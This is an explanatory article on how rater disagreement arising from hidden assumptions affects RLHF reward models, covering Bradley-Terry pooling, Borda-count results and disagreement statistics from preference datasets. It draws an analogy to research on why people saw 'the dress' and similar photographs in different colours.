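# Rater disagreement caused by stable hidden assumptions: detecting it in preference data and representing it in reward models

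## How preference data trains a reward model, and how raters come to differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A rater sees a prompt with two or more responses, together called an item, and picks the best response. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any response, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is still used for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and clarity.

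Raters often disagree about an item, and this is only partly due to carelessness. Two people can read the same item carefully and still choose opposite responses, because the item leaves something out and they fill the gap differently. A hidden prior is an assumption that a person brings to an ambiguous case without stating it, and often without noticing it. Raters who share a hidden prior tend to agree with each other on item after item, and so form a camp. Raters who share a value can form a camp too. The formula for the standard reward model cannot represent camps.

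### From comparisons to scores

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

Raters often compare responses on a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but most of that detail is lost before training. Lambert's chapter on preference data describes early work in which developers collected ratings on an eight-point scale but reduced each one to a win for A or B. The winning response only has to be better than the other, so it may still be bad. The reward model receives a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, with no record of why the rater chose as they did.

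The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. To connect scores to choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which is much older than machine learning. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 and wrote of "playing strengths", and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength, and A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e to the power r gives the form that reward models use:

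P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A's score is 1 higher than B's, and to about 88% if it is 2 higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability.

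Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) )

Suppose the model currently scores A one point above B. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. The correction to the scores is nearly three times as large when the rater picks B, because it is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the choice the rater didn't make. Over many comparisons, the scores settle where these corrections balance.

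The formula contains no term for the rater. One standard derivation, which Fang and colleagues also give, adds a random disturbance to each response's true score, and the response with the larger total is chosen. Two raters then disagree only because their random disturbances differ. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, explicitly assume that all raters share one preference mechanism. A common fix multiplies the score difference by a reliability number for each rater, so that predicted choice probabilities are closer to 50% for a careless rater than for a careful one. This helps with carelessness, but not with two careful raters who reliably choose opposite responses, because with any positive reliability the model still predicts that both will favour the same one.

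### From scores to a language model

In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. Without a constraint, the language model drifts towards odd text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Developers therefore maximise the average score minus a penalty, τ × KL. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

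This objective has an exact solution, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) uses to relate the main training methods to one another. The best model multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The odds of A against B therefore change by a factor of exp((r_A − r_B)/τ), which grows quickly with the score gap when τ is small. For example, a score gap of 0.2 corresponds to raters choosing A 55% of the time. If τ is 0.1 and the two responses started out equally likely, A becomes about seven times as likely as B, so a 55–45 preference among raters becomes roughly 88–12 in the output. Practical training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise concludes that errors in combining raters' answers can look minor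 in the reward model and grow large in the language model.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which substitutes the exact solution back into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Because this method still uses the formula, it makes the same assumption about raters.

Preference labels can come from AI models as well as people. Lambert reports in *Lecture 7* of the course accompanying the book that AI judgments have become the default, at under a cent each compared with one to ten dollars or more for a human one. Frontier laboratories still buy human preference data and guard it as a competitive advantage, though the exact mix behind the newest models is not public. For mathematics and code, developers can also use rewards that a program checks automatically. Liu and colleagues regard these as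 a complement to RLHF because the checks miss helpfulness, tone and style. AI judges can also have hidden assumptions. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little bias, while AI data is biased with little noise. A single AI judge that always assumed the same kind of reader would produce consistent labels, which would not show that people would have disagreed.

### Guessing who is asking

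A rater might compare two responses to the prompt "Explain how vaccines work". Response A is short and plain, while response B is technical and names the cells and molecules involved. The better response depends on who is asking, which the prompt doesn't specify, so the rater has to guess.

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how to make such a guess. It combines what a person believed beforehand with how well each possibility explains the evidence. With only two possible askers, a lay reader and a biology student, it reads:

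P(lay | prompt) = P(prompt | lay) × P(lay) / [P(prompt | lay) × P(lay) + P(prompt | student) × P(student)]

P(lay) is the prior, the share of askers the rater assumes to be lay readers before seeing the prompt. P(prompt | lay) is the likelihood, the chance that a lay reader would write this prompt. Suppose the likelihood is 2% for lay readers and 1% for students, who tend to ask narrower questions. A nurse who spends her days answering patients might start with a prior of 70% for a lay reader. Applying the rule gives her a probability of 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.003), or 82%. A university tutor with a prior of 20% arrives at 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.008), or 33%. The nurse therefore favours A and the tutor favours B, even though both saw the same prompt and reasoned correctly.

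A prompt with more detail about the asker would bring the nurse and the tutor closer to agreement. If the asker mentions an immunology exam, and students are fifty times as likely as lay readers to do so, the nurse's estimate of the chance that the asker is a lay reader falls to under 5%, and the tutor's to about half of 1%. Hidden priors divide raters less as the prompt gives more information.

A rater's choice depends on both who they think is asking and how much they think each kind of reader would gain from the response that suits them. A is the better choice when P(lay) times a lay reader's gain from A over B exceeds P(student) times a student's gain from B over A. Suppose two raters both put the chance of a lay reader at 40%. One counts the two gains as equal and picks B. The other thinks that baffling a lay reader is twice as bad as under-teaching a student, and picks A because 0.4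 × 2 is more than 0.6. They have the same priors but choose differently because their values differ. Real raters don't do this arithmetic, but it separates beliefs from values, which a recorded choice combines.

### Four causes of disagreement

A split vote on the vaccine item could come from differences in raters' hidden priors, values, or readings of the criterion, or from a slip. These four causes call for different remedies, but a single vote for B looks the same whichever one produced it.

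If a hidden prior causes the disagreement, it should shrink once raters learn who is asking. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews and a literature review, has a similar category called "impossibility", for cases where the data do not hold enough information to determine the answer. It separates this from "subjectivity", where the answer depends on the rater's own values, feelings or beliefs. Its remedies for impossibility are to reprocess or filter the data. Filtering seems the worse option for preference data, because real users often send prompts with little context and a language model has to answer them.

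A difference in values remains even when raters have the information the prompt left out. For example, two raters who both know that the asker is a lay reader may still disagree about whether the answer should explain the full mechanism or give a simpler version that the reader will remember.

Raters can also interpret the criterion differently. Instructions commonly ask which response is more helpful, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who takes it to mean informative could choose B even while expecting a lay reader. Checking for self-contradiction will not expose the problem, because this rater is consistently answering a different question from the others. Ghafouri and colleagues say that developers should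 fix the question when raters have understood it differently, but that it may be right to tailor the model to different people when their values really differ.

Slips are misreadings, wrong clicks and lapses of attention that make a rater's answer vary from one occasion to the next. This variation is noise, whereas stable disagreement persists when the same raters judge the same item again. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of that inconsistency may have causes other than inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues describe raters who have no preference but answer because the task requires an answer, and others who form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. Xu and Jurgens separate systematic from random variation because only the systematic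 part is structure that a model can learn.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) come nearest to counting how much real disagreement comes from each cause, in *Diverging Preferences*. In two datasets where several raters had judged every pair of responses, they found opposed preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed items and labelled the likely causes, often more than one per item. Errors in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently, were a likely cause in 14% of disputed items in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Underspecified prompts were a likely cause in 20% and 22%. In 10% of disputed items in each dataset, the responses assumed different levels of expertise in the user. One of those prompts, which differs from the vaccine item only in subject, came from someone who had overheard the phrase "Schrodinger's cat"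 and wanted it explained.

These figures make it plausible that hidden priors cause a good deal of disagreement, but they don't measure how much. The researchers inferred causes from the text of the items, so they couldn't tell whether a rater who chose the simpler account of the cat had pictured a beginner or just liked simple accounts. Verbosity, the largest category at 38% and 44%, is ambiguous in the same way, since the right length also depends on who is reading. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites evidence that annotation managers tend to treat every low-agreement answer as an error, often without asking why raters disagreed.

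### The vaccine example in numbers

The vaccine item is the running example, with numbers invented to isolate one cause of disagreement. All raters share the same values and read "helpful" the same way, but 60% assume a lay reader and favour A, while 40% assume a biology student and favour B. Each rater mistakenly picks the response they do not favour 10% of the time. At that rate, a rater would contradict an earlier answer on 18% of repeated items, which is modest compared with the Abercrombie result.

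A collects 90% of the votes of the larger camp and 10% of the votes of the smaller one:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

So A wins 58% of comparisons, although each rater in the example picks A either 90% of the time or 10% of the time. A population without camps, in which every rater slightly preferred A, would produce the same 58%. A pooled reward model, fitted to all the answers as if they came from one person, cannot distinguish these two populations.

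## What a single reward model learns when raters split

In the pooled data, raters prefer A on the vaccine item by 58% to 42%. A Bradley-Terry reward model reproduces that split when it scores A above B by ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. A reward model for the lay-reader camp alone, where A wins 90% of the time, would put A ahead by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. One for the student camp alone would put B ahead by the same amount. The pooled score therefore represents a mild preference for A that none of the raters has.

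The pooled gap is smaller than the weighted average of the two camps' gaps, which is 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 2.20 = 0.44. Training matches the overall share of votes, and the formula that converts gaps to vote shares flattens out at large gaps, so strong opposite preferences cancel more than they would if the gaps were averaged.

The training loss shows how much information pooling discards. Guessing 50–50 gives a loss of 0.693 per comparison, and the pooled model barely improves on that, at 0.680. A model that knew each rater's camp would reach 0.325, because camp predicts each rater's choice on this item 90% of the time. A language model trained against the pooled model's scores, again with τ at 0.1 and even starting odds, would output A 96% of the time.

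Many developers take a majority vote on each item before training, which hides the split further. If five raters drawn at random judge the vaccine item, the majority picks A about 65% of the time and the score gap nearly doubles, to 0.61. With hundreds of raters, the label would almost always be A.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of what the reward model learns. It defines hidden context as any information that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. All four causes of disagreement described earlier fit this definition, including slips, so results about hidden context apply both to camps and to careless raters. Formally, response a has a value u(a, z) that depends on the hidden context z, and p(a, b) is the probability, over all contexts,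 that a is worth more than b, with ties counting half.

Their main theorem is that a pooled reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative:

BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over all responses b

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of responses, and a model that can give each response any score. It still holds if training adds the usual penalty on large scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a version for non-uniform sampling, in which a response's Borda count is its win rate against the responses that the sampling process tends to produce.

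The proof is short. Nudging up the score of response a changes the loss in proportion to a's predicted wins minus its actual wins. At the minimum this difference must be zero for every response, so, leaving out the penalty and writing σ for the Bradley-Terry curve,

Σ σ(r_a − r_c) = Σ p(a, c), summing over all responses c

The right-hand side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of responses. The left-hand side is f(r_a), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r_c) is the same function for every response and always rises with t. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Zermelo's original paper already contained this identity, for players whose results follow the formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed what it implies when raters' choices don't follow it.

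### A compromise that loses

Suppose the vaccine item has a third response, C, which gives the plain explanation and then names the main cells in a closing paragraph. Each camp likes C almost as much as its favourite, and no rater chooses a response by mistake.

| | Share of raters | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to lay-reader camp | 60% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Value to student camp | 40% | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
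| Average value | | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Win rate against the other two | | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

C has by far the highest average value, but the lay-reader camp ranks A first, so A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. C beats B by the same margin. The Borda count puts A first, and the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. Majority-vote labels would also put A first. They replace the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, and A wins both of its contests.

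The votes don't record how much each rater cared. If both camps valued C at 0.1 instead of 0.9, every rater would still make the same choices, but C would have the lowest average value of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover the order of average values, even with unlimited data. Their example is a college-advice chatbot. Most of its customers come from richer families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The pooled model learns to mention the grants less, which greatly harms the minority who need them.

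Some kinds of slip would help. Suppose raters judge large differences perfectly but sometimes err on close calls, such as A against C for the lay-reader camp. A then wins the Borda count only if raters get those close calls right more than 87.5% of the time. Below that, C wins, because the errors reveal that the difference is small. The 10% slip rate in the running example applies to every pair equally, so it carries no such information and leaves A on top. A theorem by Gölz and colleagues, reported in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, also suggests that careful raters do not solve this problem. It shows that the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the pooled winner's average value grows at least in proportion to how sharply raters' choices follow their values.

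Pooling does not always favour the majority's favourite. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) stresses that the Borda count rewards consensus and so produces models that feel like "the safe average". Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. In it, 60% of raters value the first response at 10 and the rest value it at 0, nearly everyone values the second at 3, and everyone values the third at 2. The first has the highest average value and wins a majority against each of the others, but the second gets the highest Borda count because it beats the third 90% of the time.

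Which response the pooled model ranks first depends partly on what else is in the set. If we added two paraphrases of B to the vaccine item, and every rater found them slightly worse than B, A would still beat each alternative 60% of the time. But B would now beat two of its four opponents every time, which would raise its win rate to 70% and put it first, even though no rater had changed their mind about A, B or C. Language models constantly produce near-duplicates, so this is a realistic worry. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours.

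Raters can also exploit the rule. If the student camp falsely reported that C is better than B, C's win rate would rise to 70% and C would beat A. Those raters would then get a response worth 0.9 to them instead of one worth nothing. Paid raters seldom have a stake in the outcome, but users who give feedback might.

No set of scores fits the original three-response votes exactly. If a single shared preference produced 60% wins for A over C and for C over B, A would beat B 69% of the time under the formula. In the votes, A beats B only 60% of the time, so the fitted scores give a compromise of 57% for each of the first two pairs and 63% for A over B. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as if they were the same, and the other from pooled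 votes that no single score can reproduce. A more detailed representation of the responses shrinks the first part but can enlarge the second, because it exposes more conflicting comparisons. In their tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest total. The misfit is a sign that raters split, but a weak one, adding only about 0.002 to the loss in the vaccine example.

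### How real reward models score split items

The theorem concerns an ideal reward model with unlimited data. Zhang and colleagues tested real reward models using individual raters' answers from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had released only aggregated answers. In MultiPref, four workers from a pool of 189 compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five of roughly 1,000 workers scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a 1-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as significant. They counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured opposite responses and at least one preference was significant. HelpSteer2's makers had removed the items with the most disagreement from its public release as part of routine cleaning.

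Agreement is even rarer when it must hold within two separate groups of raters. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each MultiPref pair, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that both groups agreed internally on only 27.6% of items.

Zhang and colleagues developed ten categories of causes using 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers labelled another 50 pairs from each to check whether they applied the categories the same way. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the share of disagreements assigned to each cause is approximate.

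| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
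| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The causes overlap, so the columns add up to about 160% and the shares within a class can't be added together. Style is the largest class in both datasets, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or underspecified prompts. The mix of causes evidently depends on the prompts, since disputes about refusals are rare in HelpSteer2 but common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a collection on harmful requests.

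The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once on majority labels and once on every rater's label, and scored 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They also tested two larger public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, on MultiPref. A good pooled model should give split items a small score gap, as in the vaccine example, and agreed items a large one. These models gave both kinds similar gaps. One model, which predicted HelpSteer2's 1–5 scores directly, separated the two responses by 1.57 points on items where no rater rejected the majority's choice and by 0.86 on items that most raters called a tie. On diverging items the gap was 1.22, somewhat smaller than on agreed items, but it rose to 1.34 where the split was stronger, with significant preferences in both directions.

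A second test measured how well a small gap identifies strongly split items. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen split item has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen item that raters agreed on, so a useless signal would score 50%. Every ordinary reward model scored below 50%, from 40% for Nemotron to 49% for Skywork, and training on every rater's label did not help. Models that predict a spread of scores did better (see "Building a reward model that represents the groups").

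This is worse than the theorem predicts, since an ideal pooled model trained on every label would show only a small gap on a 58–42 item. A real model probably does worse because it is trained on only a few votes per item and must generalise from the text. If longer answers usually win, it may score a long answer highly even on items where length is what raters disagree about. In practice, a score gap is therefore a poor measure of whether raters agreed.

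AI judges have the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model to compare MultiPref responses, it declared a winner on 73% of items where raters agreed, 74% where they diverged and 76% where they were strongly split. On a separate set of underspecified prompts, an AI judge scored responses that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and responses that asked for clarification 6.94. Asking "Is this for a class?" would be a sensible reply to the vaccine prompt, but a developer who relied on such a judge would train the model not to ask. The models in these experiments date from 2024, and newer judges may behave differently.

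Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a case where the hidden context is known. In the public dataset HH-RLHF, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The researchers fine-tuned reward models on each kind of label and on both together, then tested them on 187 pairs, each containing a safe response and a harmful one elicited by a trick prompt. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 4% and the combined model in 25%. But on ordinary prompts, the combined model picked the more helpful response almost as often as the helpfulness model did, 68% of the time compared with 73%.

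The researchers had to alter the data to get this result. In the original data, the prompts revealed which criterion applied, and the combined model learned to switch between the two. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. Pooling was harmful once the prompt no longer revealed the context, and the prompt in the vaccine item doesn't reveal it either.

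### When pooling is defensible

Pooling works well when disagreement comes mostly from slips. If every rater in the vaccine example assumed a lay reader, A would win 90% of comparisons, and more votes would only make the estimate more precise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general result, in which each rater's value for a response is the average value plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, then under a mild further condition the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value. Camps violate both requirements. In the three-response example, a rater who values A at 0.4 above average values B at 0.4 below it, so the deviations are not independent, and nobody deviates on C, so the distribution is not the same for every response.

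In the ideal case, pooling is also safe for any pair of responses that all camps rank the same way, as *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) derives from the Borda theorem. If everyone prefers an accurate answer to a fabricated one, then any rater who would choose the fabricated answer over some third response would also choose the accurate one over it, so the accurate answer has the higher win rate. But real reward models compute scores from shared features, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that this restriction can reverse even a unanimous preference. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common.

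The practical defence of pooling is that one product needs one policy. If a developer must choose between A and B and cannot learn who is asking, A is the better choice by both average value and votes. Zhang and colleagues observe that developers often want a consistent rule for disputed cases, such as refusing if any user thinks the model should. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) aims for the population's average preference, which it estimates from how long raters take to answer. Both approaches give a single policy, and neither uses the Borda count. The need for one policy is a good reason to choose a rule deliberately, whereas under pooling the loss function determines it.

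The defence of pooling is weaker for hidden priors than for values. Giving each person's wishes equal weight is at least a recognisable idea of fairness when people want different things. But the 60% who assume a lay reader are guessing about a fact, namely who is asking. If 80% of the people who send the prompt are students, A suits only 20% of askers, yet the pooled model still ranks it first. Pooling would serve askers well if the raters' assumptions happened to match the real mix of askers, but a developer can't check that without knowing what the raters assumed.

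## Evidence from colour vision that people hold different stable assumptions

Asking raters what they assumed doesn't work when they don't know they assumed anything. Vision researchers face the same problem and have made more progress on it, largely because of a photograph. In February 2015 a picture of a dress spread across the internet because some people saw a white dress with gold lace and others saw a blue dress with black lace, even on the same screen. The real dress was blue and black. The two sides disagreed about a fact, as the vaccine raters do when they guess who is asking, and few viewers realised they had guessed anything.

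### Why a viewer has to assume a light source

The light that reaches the eye from an object depends on both the lighting and the object's surface. For any band of wavelengths,

light reaching the eye = light falling on the surface × share the surface reflects

The eye registers only the product of the lighting and the surface's reflectance, and the brain has to infer the surface's colour from it. Colour constancy is the ability to do this well enough that a shirt looks the same colour at noon and under a lamp. It requires an estimate of the lighting, which people make automatically and find hard to report. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, trace the idea to the 19th-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who called such estimates unconscious inferences.

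Suppose a patch of a photograph sends the eye 1.5 times as much blue light as yellow. If the lighting also contains 1.5 times as much blue as yellow, the surface reflects both equally, so it is white or grey. If the lighting is yellowish, with only 0.75 times as much blue as yellow, the surface must reflect twice as much blue as yellow, so it is blue. The viewer knows only the light reaching the eye, so they must assume either the colour of the lighting or the colour of the surface to work out the other.

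Most scenes contain enough clues to the lighting, such as shadows, highlights and familiar objects, that everyone makes much the same estimate. The dress photograph, taken in an English shop on a winter afternoon, has conflicting clues. Wallisch (2017), in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, notes that the top of the picture suggests daylight and the bottom suggests artificial light. The raw pixels of the dress are blue and brown, and they vary along the same line from blue to yellow as natural daylight, so a viewer can attribute the blue to the fabric or to the light. Witzel and colleagues cite an experiment by Gegenfurtner and colleagues, who shifted the picture's colours off that line and found that everyone then saw similar colours.

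Such a picture reveals people's priors. If "white dress in bluish light" and "blue dress in yellowish light" predict the image equally well, the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule and the viewer's conclusion is the same as their prior. The vaccine prompt is close to this case because it gives few clues about who is asking.

### Beliefs about the light in a large survey

The constancy explanation predicts that people who assume bluish light, such as daylight or shadow, will discount the blue and see the dress as white and gold. People who assume the yellowish light of an old-fashioned bulb should discount the yellow and see it as blue and black.

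Wallisch tested this with online surveys of 13,417 people, 8,084 in a run that began in March 2015 and 5,333 in a second run a year later. In the first run, 59% recalled seeing white and gold at first, and 27% blue and black. In the second, the figures were 56% and 31%. Only about 1% said the colours switched back and forth.

People who believed the dress was in shadow were more likely to see it as white and gold. The share who saw those colours varied with this belief by about 20 percentage points in the first survey and 40 in the second. The second survey also asked what kind of light was shining on the dress. Of those with an opinion, 2,285 said artificial and 1,021 said natural. As predicted, the natural-light group saw white and gold more often.

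Wallisch suspected that these assumptions come from experience. Early risers spend more of their waking hours in daylight and late risers spend more under lamps, so early risers should be more likely to see white and gold. They were, and the share who saw white and gold rose steadily from "strong owls" to "strong larks", but the effect was smaller than the effect of beliefs about the light. Owls were also more likely to assume artificial light, but this link is weak. The reported chi-squared value of 22.4, from about 3,300 people, corresponds to an association of about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey doesn't show that experience has a larger effect than this, but it may, because sleeping habits are only a crude measure of lifetime exposure to light.

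Gender had a small, statistically unreliable effect. The share of people who saw white and gold varied with age, from about half in their late teens to just over 60% in middle age and about 30% by age 75. Wallisch lists several possible reasons, including yellowing of the lens and generational differences in lighting, and says that the data aren't enough to separate them. A single question about shadow exposed much of the division between these people, which sorting them by gender would have largely missed.

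Surprisingly, the effect of the shadow belief doubled between runs. Wallisch, who excluded nobody, guesses that the first survey attracted many people who answered without much care, because it ran at the height of the craze. If he is right, careless answers can hide half of a real difference between groups.

The survey has two more serious weaknesses. Participants reported their first percept from memory, and in the second run they often did so a year or more later, after a great deal of publicity. Their beliefs about the light may also have followed from what they saw. Someone who sees a white dress with a bluish tint could reasonably conclude that it is in shadow. The survey would then show the same correlation even if something else had determined the percept.

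### Creating disagreement on purpose

An explanation fitted to one accidental photograph might be plausible but wrong. Wallisch and Karlovich (2019), in *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks*, reasoned that if the explanation was right, they should be able to create pictures that people disagree about. Their rule was to combine a scene that leaves the colours very uncertain with an assumption that only some viewers hold.

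The researchers chose Crocs, plastic clogs that came in 28 colours, so that recognising the shoe would give viewers almost no information about its colour. They placed a pink pair on a plain black background to remove other clues, then adjusted a green light until the light coming off the shoes was close to grey. For some images they finished the adjustment digitally. They also put white tube socks in the shoes. The socks took on the colour of the light, so they looked green in the picture. Viewers who assume such socks are white can infer that the light is green and the shoe is pink, while those who don't assume this see green socks and a grey or green shoe. The researchers did the same with mint-green shoes under pinkish-orange light.

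They analysed answers from 5,762 people, who saw each picture on a separate page and could not go back. Under ordinary light, about 98% named the colour that the manufacturer intended. All five pictures divided people under coloured light. Differences in screens, colour words or attention are unlikely to explain much of that disagreement, because they would have affected answers under ordinary light too. People disagreed most about the pink shoe, which 40% called green, while pink, grey and beige each got more than 10% of answers. The mint shoes divided people less. Between 61% and 69% called them beige or orange, possibly because the pixels were close to beige.

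Participants tended to see the shoe's colour consistently across pictures. Of those who saw the most divisive shoe as pink, 86% also saw another picture of the pink shoe as pink, compared with 18% of all participants. Wallisch and Karlovich tested significance as if 16 such comparisons were independent, although the same people contributed to several of them, but differences this large are clear without the test.

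The result that gets most attention is that people who saw the socks as white were over 12 times as likely to see the most divisive shoe as pink. This is weaker evidence for a prior about socks than it appears, because anyone who infers green light, for whatever reason, will see both white socks and a pink shoe. It would be better to measure the prior outside the picture, and Wallisch and Karlovich tried this. People who wore white tube socks were more likely to see the socks as white and the shoe as pink, and the increase in pink answers was matched entirely by a decrease in green ones. But Wallisch and Karlovich admit that the effect was too weak to show that they understood this part of the phenomenon well. They also propose a control, which they had not yet run, in which the socks carry no information about the light.

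The vaccine item follows the same design rule. Its equivalent of the pictures taken in ordinary light is a version of the prompt that names the asker (see "Finding out which assumption divides the groups"). The two cases differ in that a rater who learns that the asker is a student can choose the other response, while being told that the dress is blue doesn't change what people see.

### Whether the assumption comes first

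Laboratory work gives some support to the idea that people's assumptions about the light cause what they see. Witzel and colleagues asked 31 people to adjust a coloured disc on a calibrated monitor to match each part of the dress, and later to match the light they thought was falling on it. People who assumed bluer light tended to see a yellower dress, with a correlation of −0.39, which accounts for 15% of the variation between people. Removing outliers strengthened the correlation to −0.72, which accounts for just over half. The researchers prefer the second figure because some participants seem to have matched the light in the background instead. That explanation is plausible, but the strength of the relationship remains uncertain, and the correlation doesn't show whether the assumption or the percept came first.

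A more informative test is to change the assumption and see whether the perceived colours change. Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015), in *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, pasted an identical cut-out of the dress onto a model in a scene with either obviously bluish or obviously yellowish light. Most people then saw the colours expected under that light, so the disagreement largely disappears when a picture makes the lighting clear.

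Witzel and colleagues object that a yellow or blue background can change how a colour looks through simple contrast, without any inference about the light. They made two scenes, one with the dress in shadow and one with it in sunlight, in which local contrast worked against the predicted effect. Twenty people each saw one scene and then the original photograph. Those who first saw the dress in shadow tended to see the original as white and gold, and those who first saw it in sunlight tended to see it as blue and black. The scene they saw first accounted for about 27% of the variation in how they saw the original.

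This is the most direct evidence that an assumption can determine what people see, since both groups saw the same photograph. But the experiment was very small, with nine people in one group and eleven in the other, and the researchers acknowledge that one group could by chance have contained more people who would have seen white and gold anyway.

Two other experiments fit the same account. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, compared 24 people who saw white and gold with 24 who saw blue and black. Scrambling the picture, which removed much of the information about the light, shrank the difference between the groups. If the groups had only used colour words differently, scrambling should not have had this effect. Martinovic (2019), in *Dressing Up for a BBQ on a Blurry Street*, confirmed in a questionnaire that people who saw white and gold were more likely to report light coming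 from behind the dress. Participants' ideas about what else was in the photograph were often wrong but had no relation to the colours they saw, so the assumption that mattered was specifically about light.

Biology also plays some part. Wallisch cites a twin study by Mahroo and colleagues that attributed about 33% of the variation to genes and the rest to environment. Twin studies of this kind generally count measurement error as part of the environment, so the remaining 67% doesn't measure the effect of learned assumptions. The 33% is compatible with an effect of assumptions, since sleeping habits are strongly heritable and could shape what light a person is used to. Other researchers have linked the percept to pupil size and the density of pigment in the retina. Wallisch considers the pigment effect real but too modest to explain the full range of what people see.

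### How far one assumption extends

If raters in a camp answer alike because they share a hidden prior, the vision studies suggest that the prior affects fairly few kinds of item.

Wallisch and Karlovich also showed their participants the dress and a third picture that people online had disagreed about, of a sneaker that looks pink and white to some people and grey and green to others. Nearly 90% of those who saw the most divisive Croc as pink also saw the sneaker as pink, compared with just over 10% of those who saw the Croc as green. But how people saw the Croc or the socks barely predicted how they saw the dress, which rules out a bias in colour vision that affects every picture. The researchers suggest that the Crocs and the sneaker depend on assumptions about fabric, while the dress depends on assumptions about daylight. They also point out that the difference could come from the colour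 axes, which are pink to green for the shoes and blue to yellow for the dress, and that their data can't separate the two explanations.

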